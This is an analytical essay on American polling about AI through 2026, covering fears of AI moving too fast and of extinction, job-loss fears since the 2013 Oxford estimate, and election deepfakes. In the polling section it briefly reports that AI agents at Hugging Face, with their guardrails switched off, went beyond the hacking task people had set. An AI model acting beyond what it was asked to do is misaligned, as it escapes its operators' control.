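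Only the two middle rows can be fairly compared, and they show no increase. If the earlier poll had about the same margin of error as the July one, the true change was probably between a 7-point fall and a 3-point rise.

The top and bottom rows don't show that Americans became calmer after the break-ins. The answers from early May add up to 100 percent, so YouGov apparently offered no "not sure" option, while 11 or 12 percent of respondents in the next two polls gave none of the three answers. Among people who did pick one of the three, the share saying "too fast" was 71 percent in early May, 74 percent around the start of June and 71 percent in July. AP-NORC's figure comes from a different kind of sample, and levels vary between pollsters anyway. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Fox News poll from January 2026 in which 59 percent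 said AI was moving too quickly.

YouGov's July poll began only four days after OpenAI's admission, so some respondents may not have heard the news. Quinnipiac University published a later poll on September 30, after METR's report. In that poll, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55 percent in March. The share expecting more good than harm was 34 percent both times.

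That is a better test of whether the news registered with people, but the question is about daily life, and a break-in at Hugging Face didn't affect most people's daily lives. A person could become much more afraid of rogue agents and still give Quinnipiac the same answer as in March.

Public opinion about AI did shift in 2026. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's interviews in February–March and June–July, opposition to new data centers in respondents' area rose from 49 to 61 percent, far more than chance would explain. The largest well-measured shift of the year was therefore about buildings in people's own neighborhoods, and it happened before OpenAI admitted anything.

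### Extinction questions, which don't match

Polls about human extinction seem at first to show a very large jump between spring and September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports one of the September polls, which Politico ran with over 2,000 adults.

| Poll, 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 31–April 2 | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% concerned |
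| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | Whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence | 22% agreed, 50% disagreed |
| The Argument, May 29–June 3 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters said yes |
| Politico, September | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds said at least "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac University, published September 30 | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned |

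These questions all differ. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in five could sensibly have denied in June that extinction was "likely" and still have called the chance "moderate" in September. Which answers are counted matters just as much. Politico also found 17 percent "almost certain" that AI could wipe humanity out, and a writer who compared that with The Argument's 27 percent could report a fall.

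Quinnipiac's 73 percent has the same problem. "Could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end", so the 28-point gap with YouGov's spring figure may be due more to wording than to news. Quinnipiac had also asked about concern in March, but that question was simply "How concerned are you about AI". The "very concerned" share was 38 percent both times, but because the questions differed, this is probably a coincidence rather than a sign of stable opinion.

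Monmouth University's January 2023 poll, which found 55 percent, used wording closer to Quinnipiac's, so concern about extinction may well have grown since then. But the two polls can't show whether any of that growth came after July 2026.

Policy questions from the same month suggest how much the answer options alone can affect poll results. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause in development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. The 18-point gap between 48 and 30 percent is larger than the change in responses to any matched question that summer.

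### What else happened in September

Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to the break-ins. Around the second week of the month, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. News of the Medicare breach also came out that month. Nearly all the "after" polls date from these weeks.

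The warnings could have moved opinion, because many people seem to have taken them seriously. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet only 26 percent told Politico that those leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt. People can apparently distrust executives and still believe their warnings about their own products.

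There are some signs that public worry rose. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll of September 18–21. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain in the week of the warnings. The American midterm campaign can't fully explain the rise in Britain, which had no midterms. These reports and the flat answers on pace in late July loosely fit the view that warnings from inside the industry alarmed people more than the break-in had. The fit is only loose because news can take weeks to reach people and the questions differed.

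The campaign for the November midterms also makes the US polls harder to interpret. Data centers featured in major races, and President Trump opposed a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage, so the totals may hide opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans. Around the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. The figures were 68 and 56 percent by late July, and 76 and 54 percent in AP-NORC's September poll. The gap between the parties widened each time, though its exact size is unreliable because the party subgroups are small and AP-NORC's sample is different.

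Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* shows the same thing over a longer period. In August 2026, 46 percent of Americans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, barely different from late 2024. But over that period, confidence had fallen from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and risen from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Fear of extinction seems less partisan. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and the "almost certain" group was evenly split. A question about pace divides the parties more, perhaps because it is partly about regulation.

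The Annenberg panel could separate some of these influences. Of its 1,330 spring respondents, 1,241 took part again in the summer. Interviewing the same people again removes the differences that come from polling a new sample each time, which makes small changes easier to see. The summer interviews ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's admission, which makes them an almost ideal baseline.

Interviews with the same people in August would have measured the effect of the break-in before the September warnings began. A wave in October would also reflect the warnings, and one after the election on November 3 could show whether the parties' views had converged again. The later the next wave, the harder it will be to separate these effects. The panel would also need new questions, because the 13 areas of AI impact it has been asked about, from medical research to children's safety, don't include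 loss of control.

### The mechanism people have in mind

What people worry about could also change while their level of worry stays the same. Quinnipiac came closest to asking about this in September, when 52 percent said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are much more worried about what people will do with AI than about AI itself.

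He is right about the ranking, but a ranking from one date can't show whether people changed their views. If 15 percent would have chosen autonomous agents in May, the break-ins had a large effect, and if 33 percent would have, they had none. People can also put human misuse first and still take the other danger seriously. Since 52 percent of Americans put misuse first and 73 percent expressed concern about human survival, at least a quarter must have done both. CBS News found in the same month that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

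Putting misuse first isn't obviously a mistake either, because the victim in July was a company, whereas AI-enabled fraud and fake sexual images had already harmed individual people.

The two dangers are also harder to separate than the question implies. At Hugging Face, people had chosen the hacking task and switched off the guardrails, and the agents then did something nobody had asked for. Hacking is just as ambiguous as a poll answer. WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) lists hacking and job loss among the risks Americans had in mind in October, but a respondent who worries about AI and hacking may be thinking of a criminal using a chatbot.

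Pollsters changed their vocabulary, with Quinnipiac referring to "autonomous AI agents", but ordinary people may have changed theirs less. In the Associated Press story that Fortune carried in October, Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. His own main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A better test than one man's comments would be to ask a large sample to describe in their own words how AI might get out of control, then count how many mention a single machine and how many mention groups of agents.

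## Job loss, 2013 to 2026

The fear that self-driving trucks will put truck drivers out of work is more than ten years old, and a famous estimate helped spread it. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and his colleague Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. When the paper appeared that September, US unemployment was still above 7 percent, and some economists thought computers might be one reason.

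### What the 47 percent meant

Frey and Osborne began their estimate with 70 occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the official description of each one and asked whether existing technology, given enough data, could do all of its tasks. They gave the occupation a 1 for yes and a 0 for no, and they picked only occupations they felt sure about.

They then took nine measures of every occupation from a US Department of Labor database. The nine stood for three kinds of work that machines did badly in 2013: handling objects in cluttered places (finger dexterity, for example), creative work (originality) and social work (persuasion). An algorithm learned how the nine measures related to the 70 labels. It used that relationship to give each of 702 occupations a number, f, that was higher the more automatable the occupation looked, and it turned f into a probability:

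probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of about 1.3 gives 0.79, the score for heavy truck drivers. Cashiers scored 0.97. Telemarketers had the highest score, 0.99, and recreational therapists had the lowest, 0.003.

To check the method, they trained the algorithm on half of their labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, because the labels were the researchers' opinions and nobody had yet seen most of these occupations automated. Some of the algorithm's predictions also contradicted the labels. For example, the researchers had labeled waiters as not automatable, but the algorithm gave them a 0.94 probability of automation.

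The 47 percent is the share of employment in occupations that scored above 0.7, the cutoff for high risk. That is about 65 million of the 138 million jobs in the study. A cutoff of 0.8 would have excluded truck drivers, carpenters and bartenders.

So the figure described what machines might be able to do. It left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that might appear. Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their timescale was an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two".

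### How a score became a forecast

Most headlines dropped these qualifications. Coelli and Borland (2019), two Australian economists, complained in The Conversation that newspapers had been announcing massive job losses for about five years and that most of the claims came from this one study. Their article, *Should we believe headlines claiming nearly half of all jobs will be lost*, reported that scholars had cited the study more than 4,300 times. The New Statesman reported that a chief architect of Finland's 2017–18 basic income experiment had also cited the number.

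A claim that half of all jobs would become technically automatable had turned into a claim that half of all workers would lose their jobs, and critics then judged it on that basis. In September 2022, the technology policy think tank ITIF published a piece with a headline that began "Oops". The piece treated the 47 percent figure as a failed prediction of job loss (ITIF, 2022).

Frey and Osborne share the blame with journalists. Their paper contains both disclaimers and predictions, and the predictions made better headlines. They wrote that "truck driving will soon be automated", and that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations automated first. A reader who expected drivers to lose their jobs within a decade or two had not misread those passages.

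Other researchers got much smaller numbers. The New Statesman cites a 2018 OECD estimate that 10 percent of US jobs were at high risk. The OECD's researchers looked at the tasks individual workers reported doing, and many people in "automatable" occupations spend part of their day on tasks a machine can't do. Frey told the magazine that his own estimate was still "the most methodologically solid prediction out there."

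### Drivers, cashiers and factory workers

In the years after the paper, the people who felt most at risk tended to have low incomes and no degree. Rosoff (2015) reported a YouGov poll in which 57 percent of Americans with incomes under $40,000 were at least a little worried that technology would eliminate their job, compared with 37 percent of those earning over $80,000.

Two bigger surveys followed in 2017. In *Automation in Everyday Life*, Smith and Anderson (2017) asked 4,135 adults about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs, and 72 percent were worried. Eighty-one percent expected many people who drive for a living to lose their jobs if driverless vehicles became widespread. Sixty-five percent thought that within 20 years most shopping would involve little or no contact with an employee.

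That autumn Gallup and Northeastern University surveyed 3,297 adults by mail. Among workers, 73 percent thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Respondents who expected a net loss then chose which of 12 sectors would lose jobs first. Construction and manufacturing led with 62 percent, followed by retail with 55 and transportation with 52. Only 9 percent named law and public policy. Among workers without a bachelor's degree, 28 percent worried about their own jobs, compared with 15 percent of graduates.

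These answers resemble the 2013 ranking, but respondents could have given them without knowing about the Oxford paper. Gallup suggested that people were thinking of factory robots, the self-checkout machines they already used, and news stories about self-driving cars.

Many people also expected machines to replace office workers. Around half of Smith and Anderson's respondents thought machines would probably replace software engineers and legal clerks within their lifetimes, and a sizable majority thought the same of insurance claims processors. This is easy to forget now that the threat to programmers seems sudden.

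### Office workers and graduates

ChatGPT changed how people usually pictured a machine that takes jobs. Pew Research Center (2023) wrote that technology had often automated physical tasks, such as factory work, but that AI worked more like "human brainpower".

| Part | The fear around 2017 | The fear by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Robots, driverless vehicles and self-checkout machines | Chatbots and AI agents, as well as robots |
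| Mechanism | A machine takes over a whole occupation | Employers need fewer people for computer work and hire fewer beginners |
| Victim | Factory workers, drivers and cashiers | Office workers, programmers and young graduates too |
| Scale | Up to half of all jobs | Fewer jobs overall, with no agreed number |
| Timing | Within a decade or two | Still within a decade or two |

The clearest sign of the change is that college graduates became more worried. Gallup has repeatedly asked American workers whether they fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete. The Columbian reported that the share who do rose from 15 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2023. It more than doubled among college-educated workers and stayed at a little over 20 percent among those without a college education. Practically all of the increase therefore came from graduates, who had felt safest in 2017.

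Opinion about particular occupations changed less. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center asked the public and AI experts in 2024 which occupations would have fewer jobs in 20 years because of AI. The table compares the public's figures for factory workers and software engineers, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), with the 2013 scores.

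| Occupation | Score in 2013 | Public expecting fewer jobs, 2024 | Experts expecting fewer jobs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 73% | 73% |
| Factory workers | 0.97 for team assemblers | 67% | 60% or more |
| Journalists | 0.11 for reporters | 59% | 60% |
| Software engineers | 0.04 for application developers | 48% | About the same as the public |
| Truck drivers | 0.79 | 33% | 62% |
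| Lawyers | 0.04 | 23% | 38% |

Two years after ChatGPT's release, cashiers and factory workers were still at the top of the public's list of workers likely to lose jobs to AI. The figure for software engineers was about the same as in 2017, though the questions differed. People seem to have added office workers to the list without removing anyone, except perhaps truck drivers. The drop from 81 percent for drivers in 2017 is partly due to the wording of the 2017 question, which asked respondents to imagine that driverless vehicles were already widespread.

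After 2024, fear of job loss grew fastest among young adults. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected fewer jobs over ten years rose from 62 to 75 percent in one year. Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that 81 percent of Generation Z, born from 1997 on, expected fewer job opportunities, a higher share than in any older generation.

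Unlike the other three polls, CBS News (2026) found in May that adults under 30 were the age group least likely to expect fewer jobs, at 57 percent, compared with 65 percent of all adults. The poll had about 415 respondents under 30, giving a margin of error of roughly six points for that group, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap with the other polls. CBS used YouGov's opt-in panel, which also gave unusual age results on human extinction. The other three polls used probability samples and deserve more weight. None of these age breakdowns separates young graduates from other young people, so the idea that graduates in particular are frightened is based mostly on Gallup's earlier figures by education.

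### Fear for the job market and for one's own job

By the summer of 2026, every major polling series on the job market was at or near its peak. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that the share of workers in Gallup's poll who feared losing their own jobs to technology had also climbed, to 27 percent.

| Pollster | What respondents expected or feared | Results |
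|---|---|---|
| Pew | Fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% in 2024, 71% in 2026 |
| Bentley-Gallup | Fewer US jobs over 10 years | 75% before 2025, 73% in 2025, 79% in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac | Fewer job opportunities | 56% in April 2025, 70% in March 2026 |
| Gallup | Technology making their own job obsolete | 15% in 2021, 22% in 2023, 20% in 2025, 27% in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac | AI making their own job obsolete | 21% in April 2025, 30% in March 2026 |
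| YouGov | AI costing them their job or some hours | 35% in July 2023, 35% in June 2025 |
| YouGov | Fewer jobs in their own industry | 48% in August 2024, 31% in June 2025 |

In the last row, the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell by 17 points in under a year, far more than sampling error would produce. This conflicts with the common story that fear has risen steadily since ChatGPT. Workers may have become less worried after they started using AI and saw no colleagues lose their jobs. Both Gallup series were also slightly lower in 2025 than before, which fits a small dip, though two-point changes could easily be noise. Fear rose afterward, but not in every survey. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent expected fewer US jobs, with no significant change since September 2025.

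YouGov has also asked working Americans twice a year since January 2021 how worried they are that their type of work "could be automated within your lifetime". Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) recommends this tracker as one of the few recurring surveys on AI. But each wave covers only 460 to 568 adults, according to Our World in Data's *How worried are Americans about being automated out of a job?* (2026), so consecutive waves would have to differ by about six points before anyone could be confident that opinion had changed. The tracker is therefore better for spotting a drift over several years than for finding the month when worry began.

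Far more people expected AI to hurt the job market than expected it to hurt their own jobs in every poll that asked about both. The gap was 50 points in Gallup's 2017 survey and 40 points in Quinnipiac University's 2026 poll. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seemed to find it easier to predict a weaker job market than to imagine being hurt by it themselves. In July 2026, Semafor reported that Americans similarly expected robots to start taking jobs within five years, but did not expect to lose their own.

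People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still expect to keep their own without deceiving themselves. Suppose AI eliminates one job in ten. In a room of 100 workers, all could correctly predict that there will be fewer jobs, and 90 could correctly predict that they will keep theirs. If 30 are worried about their own jobs, as in the Quinnipiac poll, that is already three times the number who will lose one. The gap between the two expectations would be evidence of denial only if most jobs were going to disappear.

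Some workers also expect something milder than dismissal. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52 percent of workers were worried about the future use of AI in the workplace, but 32 percent thought it would reduce their opportunities in the long run.

### The labor market in late 2026

The national figures show little sign of mass displacement. HRD America reported in December 2026 that US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, well below its level when the 47 percent estimate came out. But hiring had stalled, and payrolls had fallen by 6,000 jobs since October.

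Unemployment can stay low while hiring stalls, as long as companies keep the people they have. This hurts people leaving college, who find that companies aren't recruiting, while those who already have jobs may notice nothing. If AI's first effect is that companies leave junior posts empty, the harm will be hard to see in layoffs and will fall mainly on people looking for their first job.

The public had noticed the weak job market. In *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, Brown and Rothschild (2026) describe a sharp rise in the share of adults who are very concerned that people who want work can't find it, which was 27 percent in July 2022. They suggest that fear of AI may be undermining confidence before AI has taken many jobs. They may be right, but stalled hiring is enough to make people worry about finding work, whatever caused it.

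Direct counts of jobs lost to AI vary widely. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge well over 1.5 million people in a typical month. Goldman also estimated that data center construction had added 319,000 jobs above trend, though few laid-off copywriters are likely to have moved into that work.

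Asking workers gives a much bigger number. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed adults, in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 3 percent would be nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. The poll also left out everyone who had lost a job and not found another. But 3 percent of 1,250 is fewer than 40 respondents, and workers who lose a job can't always tell why. In 2017, long before ChatGPT, Smith and Anderson found that 2 percent of adults said an employer had at some point replaced them with a machine or program. In the 2026 poll, 6 percent said they had found a job that AI created, so by this measure AI had helped more people than it had displaced.

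Company statements are weak evidence of whether AI is replacing workers. Executives have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, because investors would rather hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or that sales are falling. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, or because they expect AI to do the work later, so AI is the reason for the layoff even though it has not replaced anybody yet.

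But executives also have a reason to keep quiet about replacing workers with AI. In the CBS News poll, 78 percent of Americans thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and few employers would want the same reputation. A count of announced layoffs also misses vacancies that are never advertised, freelancers who stop getting commissions, and workers at firms that lose business to competitors with better software. The true number could be well above or well below 208,000, and counting more announcements won't show which.

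### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records provide better evidence. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. They sorted occupations by exposure to generative AI, meaning how much of the work it could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, employment had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed workers. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. By July 2025, employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20 percent below its late 2022 peak.

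They suggest this is because AI has learned what is in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, but less of what people learn through years of practice.

Something other than AI may explain the pattern. In 2022, interest rates rose sharply, a change in tax rules made it more expensive to employ software developers, and technology companies had already hired too many people during the pandemic. All of these would hit junior technology workers hard. The Stanford economists anticipated part of this objection by comparing exposed and less exposed workers inside the same company, which removes any shock that affects the whole company equally. The pattern also survived when they left out technology firms. These checks answer the objection about overhiring fairly well, but they are less convincing against the possibility that companies short of money always cut junior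 office staff first.

Two months later Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at Yale and the Brookings Institution studied the whole economy in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*. They compared how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed in the early years of office computers and the internet. The mix was changing a little faster than in those periods, but the change had begun before ChatGPT, and they found no discernible disruption.

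These two studies can both be right, though people often cite them against each other. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent fall in their employment would remove about a quarter of one percent of all jobs, which is too few to show clearly in any national statistic. The disagreement is about what comes next, and economists were still divided on that in the summer of 2026. McClain and Park point to some who warned that AI threatened jobs and others who argued that it was creating them.

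### What became of the 2013 ranking

The number of heavy-truck drivers rose by more than a quarter between 2013 and 2023, from about 1.6 million to about 2.0 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of employers. If the scores had worked as a timeline, these drivers would have been among the first to lose their jobs. There were about 3.3 million cashiers in both years, despite self-checkout machines.

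The ranking gave computer programmers 0.48, in the middle of the range, and application developers 0.042. Programmers mainly write code to someone else's design, while developers also decide what the software should do. The number of programmers fell by roughly 60 percent, from about 310,000 in 2013 to about 120,000 in 2023, while the number of software developers of all kinds grew from about 1.0 million to about 1.7 million.

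The number of programmers had already fallen to about 130,000 by May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. Many had presumably become "developers" as employers changed job titles, and the Bureau revised its occupational categories during that period. Still, the ranking did put the shrinking occupation above the growing one. The figures end before AI agents could take on long programming tasks, so they are weak evidence about programmers' prospects in 2026.

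Some high-scoring occupations did shrink, including telemarketers, whose numbers fell by more than half, but overall the scores were a poor guide. Coelli and Borland, who called the predictions "anything but accurate", tested the scores against changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018 in their working paper *Behind the headline number*. The scores added nothing to an older method based on how routine an occupation's tasks are. The paper attributes much of the failure to the first step in producing the scores, in which a group of researchers judged by eye which occupations a machine could fully take over.

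A deeper problem was the order in which Frey and Osborne expected machines to improve. They predicted a first wave that would take over transportation, production and office support, then a slowdown while engineers worked on dexterity, and only later a second wave that would reach creative and social work. They thought programmers would have to spell out what makes an idea good before a computer could be creative. Language and image models instead learned from enormous numbers of examples, so writing, illustration and code became automatable before carpet laying, which had scored 0.87.

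In 2022 the think tank ITIF dismissed the fear of job loss because AI could generate "cool pictures" but couldn't build a robot to lay carpet. Both claims were true, but AI's ability to generate pictures threatened illustrators' work. By December 2026 Goldman saw AI weighing on jobs in graphic design, marketing, customer service and parts of technology. "The Future of Employment" had estimated the probability of computerisation in 2013 at 0.08 for graphic designers and 0.01 for marketing managers.

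Frey and Osborne had also expected low-paid workers with little education to bear most of the losses. They did write that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", but their own algorithm's estimate contradicted this. Ten years later they published a reassessment, which Meyer (2023) reported under a headline quoting their new view, *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*.

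### Wrong for a decade, or early?

There is a strong case that the public was simply wrong about job losses up to 2022. Large majorities expected them, and Monmouth University found that about the same share of people in 2015 and 2023 thought AI would hurt jobs and the economy. Between those years, apart from the pandemic, unemployment fell to some of its lowest levels in half a century. The occupations people worried about most either grew or stayed about the same size.

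People who feared job losses may have been early rather than wrong. Most of the questions covered the next 10 or 20 years, or a lifetime, so falling unemployment in 2019 didn't refute the answers. This kind of change is also slow to show up in statistics. Frey and Osborne recount how Elizabeth I refused to patent a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would make beggars of her subjects, and how machine-breakers rioted across England from 1811 to 1816. Economic historians still disagree about how workers fared. Frey and Osborne cite one estimate that British real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, and another that working-class living standards rose by less than 15 percent in the century to 1870. If the second estimate is right, a weaver could have been right to fear what the machines would do to his own life, even if he was wrong about the future of employment.

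That defense works for the general forecast, but not for predictions of who would lose their jobs. Someone who in 2017 expected robots to replace factory workers was not making an early prediction about chatbots and junior programmers. If any fear about jobs counts as a correct early warning of any later job loss, no such fear can ever be wrong. The half of Americans who named software engineers in 2017 have a better claim to foresight, and may yet be right.

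People's fears for their own jobs have been better timed than their fears for the job market. Graduates grew more worried about their jobs between 2021 and 2023, and the decline in young people's employment that the Stanford economists found began in late 2022. If AI caused that decline, these workers noticed the danger at about the time it arrived, at least two years before economists measured it. The forecast for the job market is harder to judge because Pew's 2024 question covered the next 20 years, which end in 2044.

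## Deepfakes in elections, 2018 to 2026

The prediction that a fake video will swing an election is easier to test than forecasts about jobs, which may not be checkable for decades. This is because Americans hold a national election every two years and have held five since the warnings began.

### Warnings without fakes, 2018 to 2022

In April 2018 BuzzFeed published a video in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. The comedian Jordan Peele supplied the voice, and the video was meant to warn viewers how convincing such fakes would become. That summer Senator Marco Rubio asked an audience to imagine Russia using a deepfake during an election. No deepfake is known to have affected the midterms that November.

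The fake that caused the most alarm in Washington in 2019 was a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that somebody had slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. It didn't involve AI. Researchers call this a cheap fake, meaning misleading material made with ordinary editing or taken out of context. That year, Pew Research Center found that 63 percent of Americans thought altered or made-up videos and images caused a great deal of confusion about current events.

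The 2020 election passed in much the same way. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, says that people had very similar fears before the 2020 and 2024 elections, and that those about 2020 did not come true.

In 2022 the technology was still hard to use. A fake video that March showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender, but the head didn't match the body and few people seem to have believed it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, had been public for less than three months when Americans voted in November, and cheap voice cloning became widely available only in 2023. Up to this point the prediction had failed mainly on timing, and nobody yet knew what would happen once convincing fakes were easy to make.

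### The 2024 election

By 2024, deepfakes were easy to produce. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term risk facing the world, partly because of AI. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) cites a poll from six weeks before the US election in which more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned about the use of AI to spread misleading information. Some people did use AI that way, so the concern was reasonable, but respondents could hold it without believing that fakes would decide the election.

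The case that seemed to confirm the fear also came in January, when New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A New Orleans street magician had created the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024). The American political consultant who hired him said afterward that he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Biden won the primary easily. The Federal Communications Commission soon banned AI-generated voices in robocalls and fined the consultant $6 million.

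Nothing comparable followed in the US. Foreign operations tried to mislead voters, but they hired actors more often than they used deepfakes. In one video, which analysts traced to a Russian network, a real woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. The AI images that spread furthest mostly illustrated things people were already saying. For example, after Trump and JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, supporters posted large numbers of AI pictures of animals online.

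The closest match to the original prediction happened in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake audio clip appeared to capture the leading pro-European candidate planning electoral fraud. His party lost by about five points. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the evidence on AI and elections, attributes the loss mostly to distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia. The margin supports that explanation because five points is a lot for one clip to account for, although nobody measured how many people changed their vote after hearing it.

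### Seventy-eight cases from around the world

Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024 by whether somebody had intended to deceive. A fake recording of a candidate counted as deceptive, while parody, a chatbot's mistake and an openly translated speech did not. Half of the cases, 39, involved no deceptive intent. The largest group of these came from campaigns that used AI to improve their own materials. For example, a Californian candidate lost his voice to laryngitis, so he used an AI clone of his voice to speak to voters and told them he was doing so.

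For the other 39, they estimated what it would have cost to make a similar fake without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert, and the estimate never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One of the supposed deepfakes in the database turned out to be a video of a hired actor. Four others were financial scams that used politicians' faces, so only 35 were deceptive political messages.

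The essay argues more broadly that the hard part was always getting people to see and believe a fake, not making one. Anyone could already invent a quotation. Most people who believe a political falsehood already agree with its message, so they don't need a realistic video, and a better video is unlikely to persuade those who disagree.

The cost estimates are the weaker half of the argument. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one fake, but it is hundreds of times what the Biden recording cost, and a forger who hires an impersonator has to trust him to keep quiet. The estimates also apply to the fakes made in 2024, which were mostly still images and short audio clips. A realistic one-minute video of an opponent would have been much harder to produce without AI.

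Simon and Altay collected other counts, which agree that AI accounted for little of the misinformation that researchers and fact-checkers found in 2024.

| Place | What researchers or fact-checkers examined | Share that involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items that professional fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked | About 6% |
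| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

In Britain, researchers confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation during the whole general election campaign.

A small share of misinformation could still do damage if each item were unusually persuasive. The review's evidence on this point, probably its best, is older research on political persuasion in general. One analysis combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another study, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the effect was very small. If hundreds of professional ads barely influence voters, a single fake video probably won't influence them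 much either.

Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on the 2024 elections but not subtle ones. They reason that a fake that swayed many voters would have left traces, such as a result that differed widely from the polls.

### Too little data to be sure

In a Brookings Institution article, Brennen and colleagues agree that the worst predictions for 2024 did not come true, but they call it just as premature to declare that AI hadn't mattered. They had tried to build an archive of AI use in American political communication, with help from the main association of political consultants, and collected 71 examples.

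They explain why the number was so low. Consultants submitted very little, perhaps because voters dislike the technology. Google and Meta label political ads that contain AI material, but neither included the label in the data that researchers can download, so research assistants had to look through the ads one at a time for a small gray line reading "digitally created". Three other databases also had fewer than 100 examples each. A fourth, at Purdue University, included posts by ordinary users but still had just under 500 examples going back to 2017.

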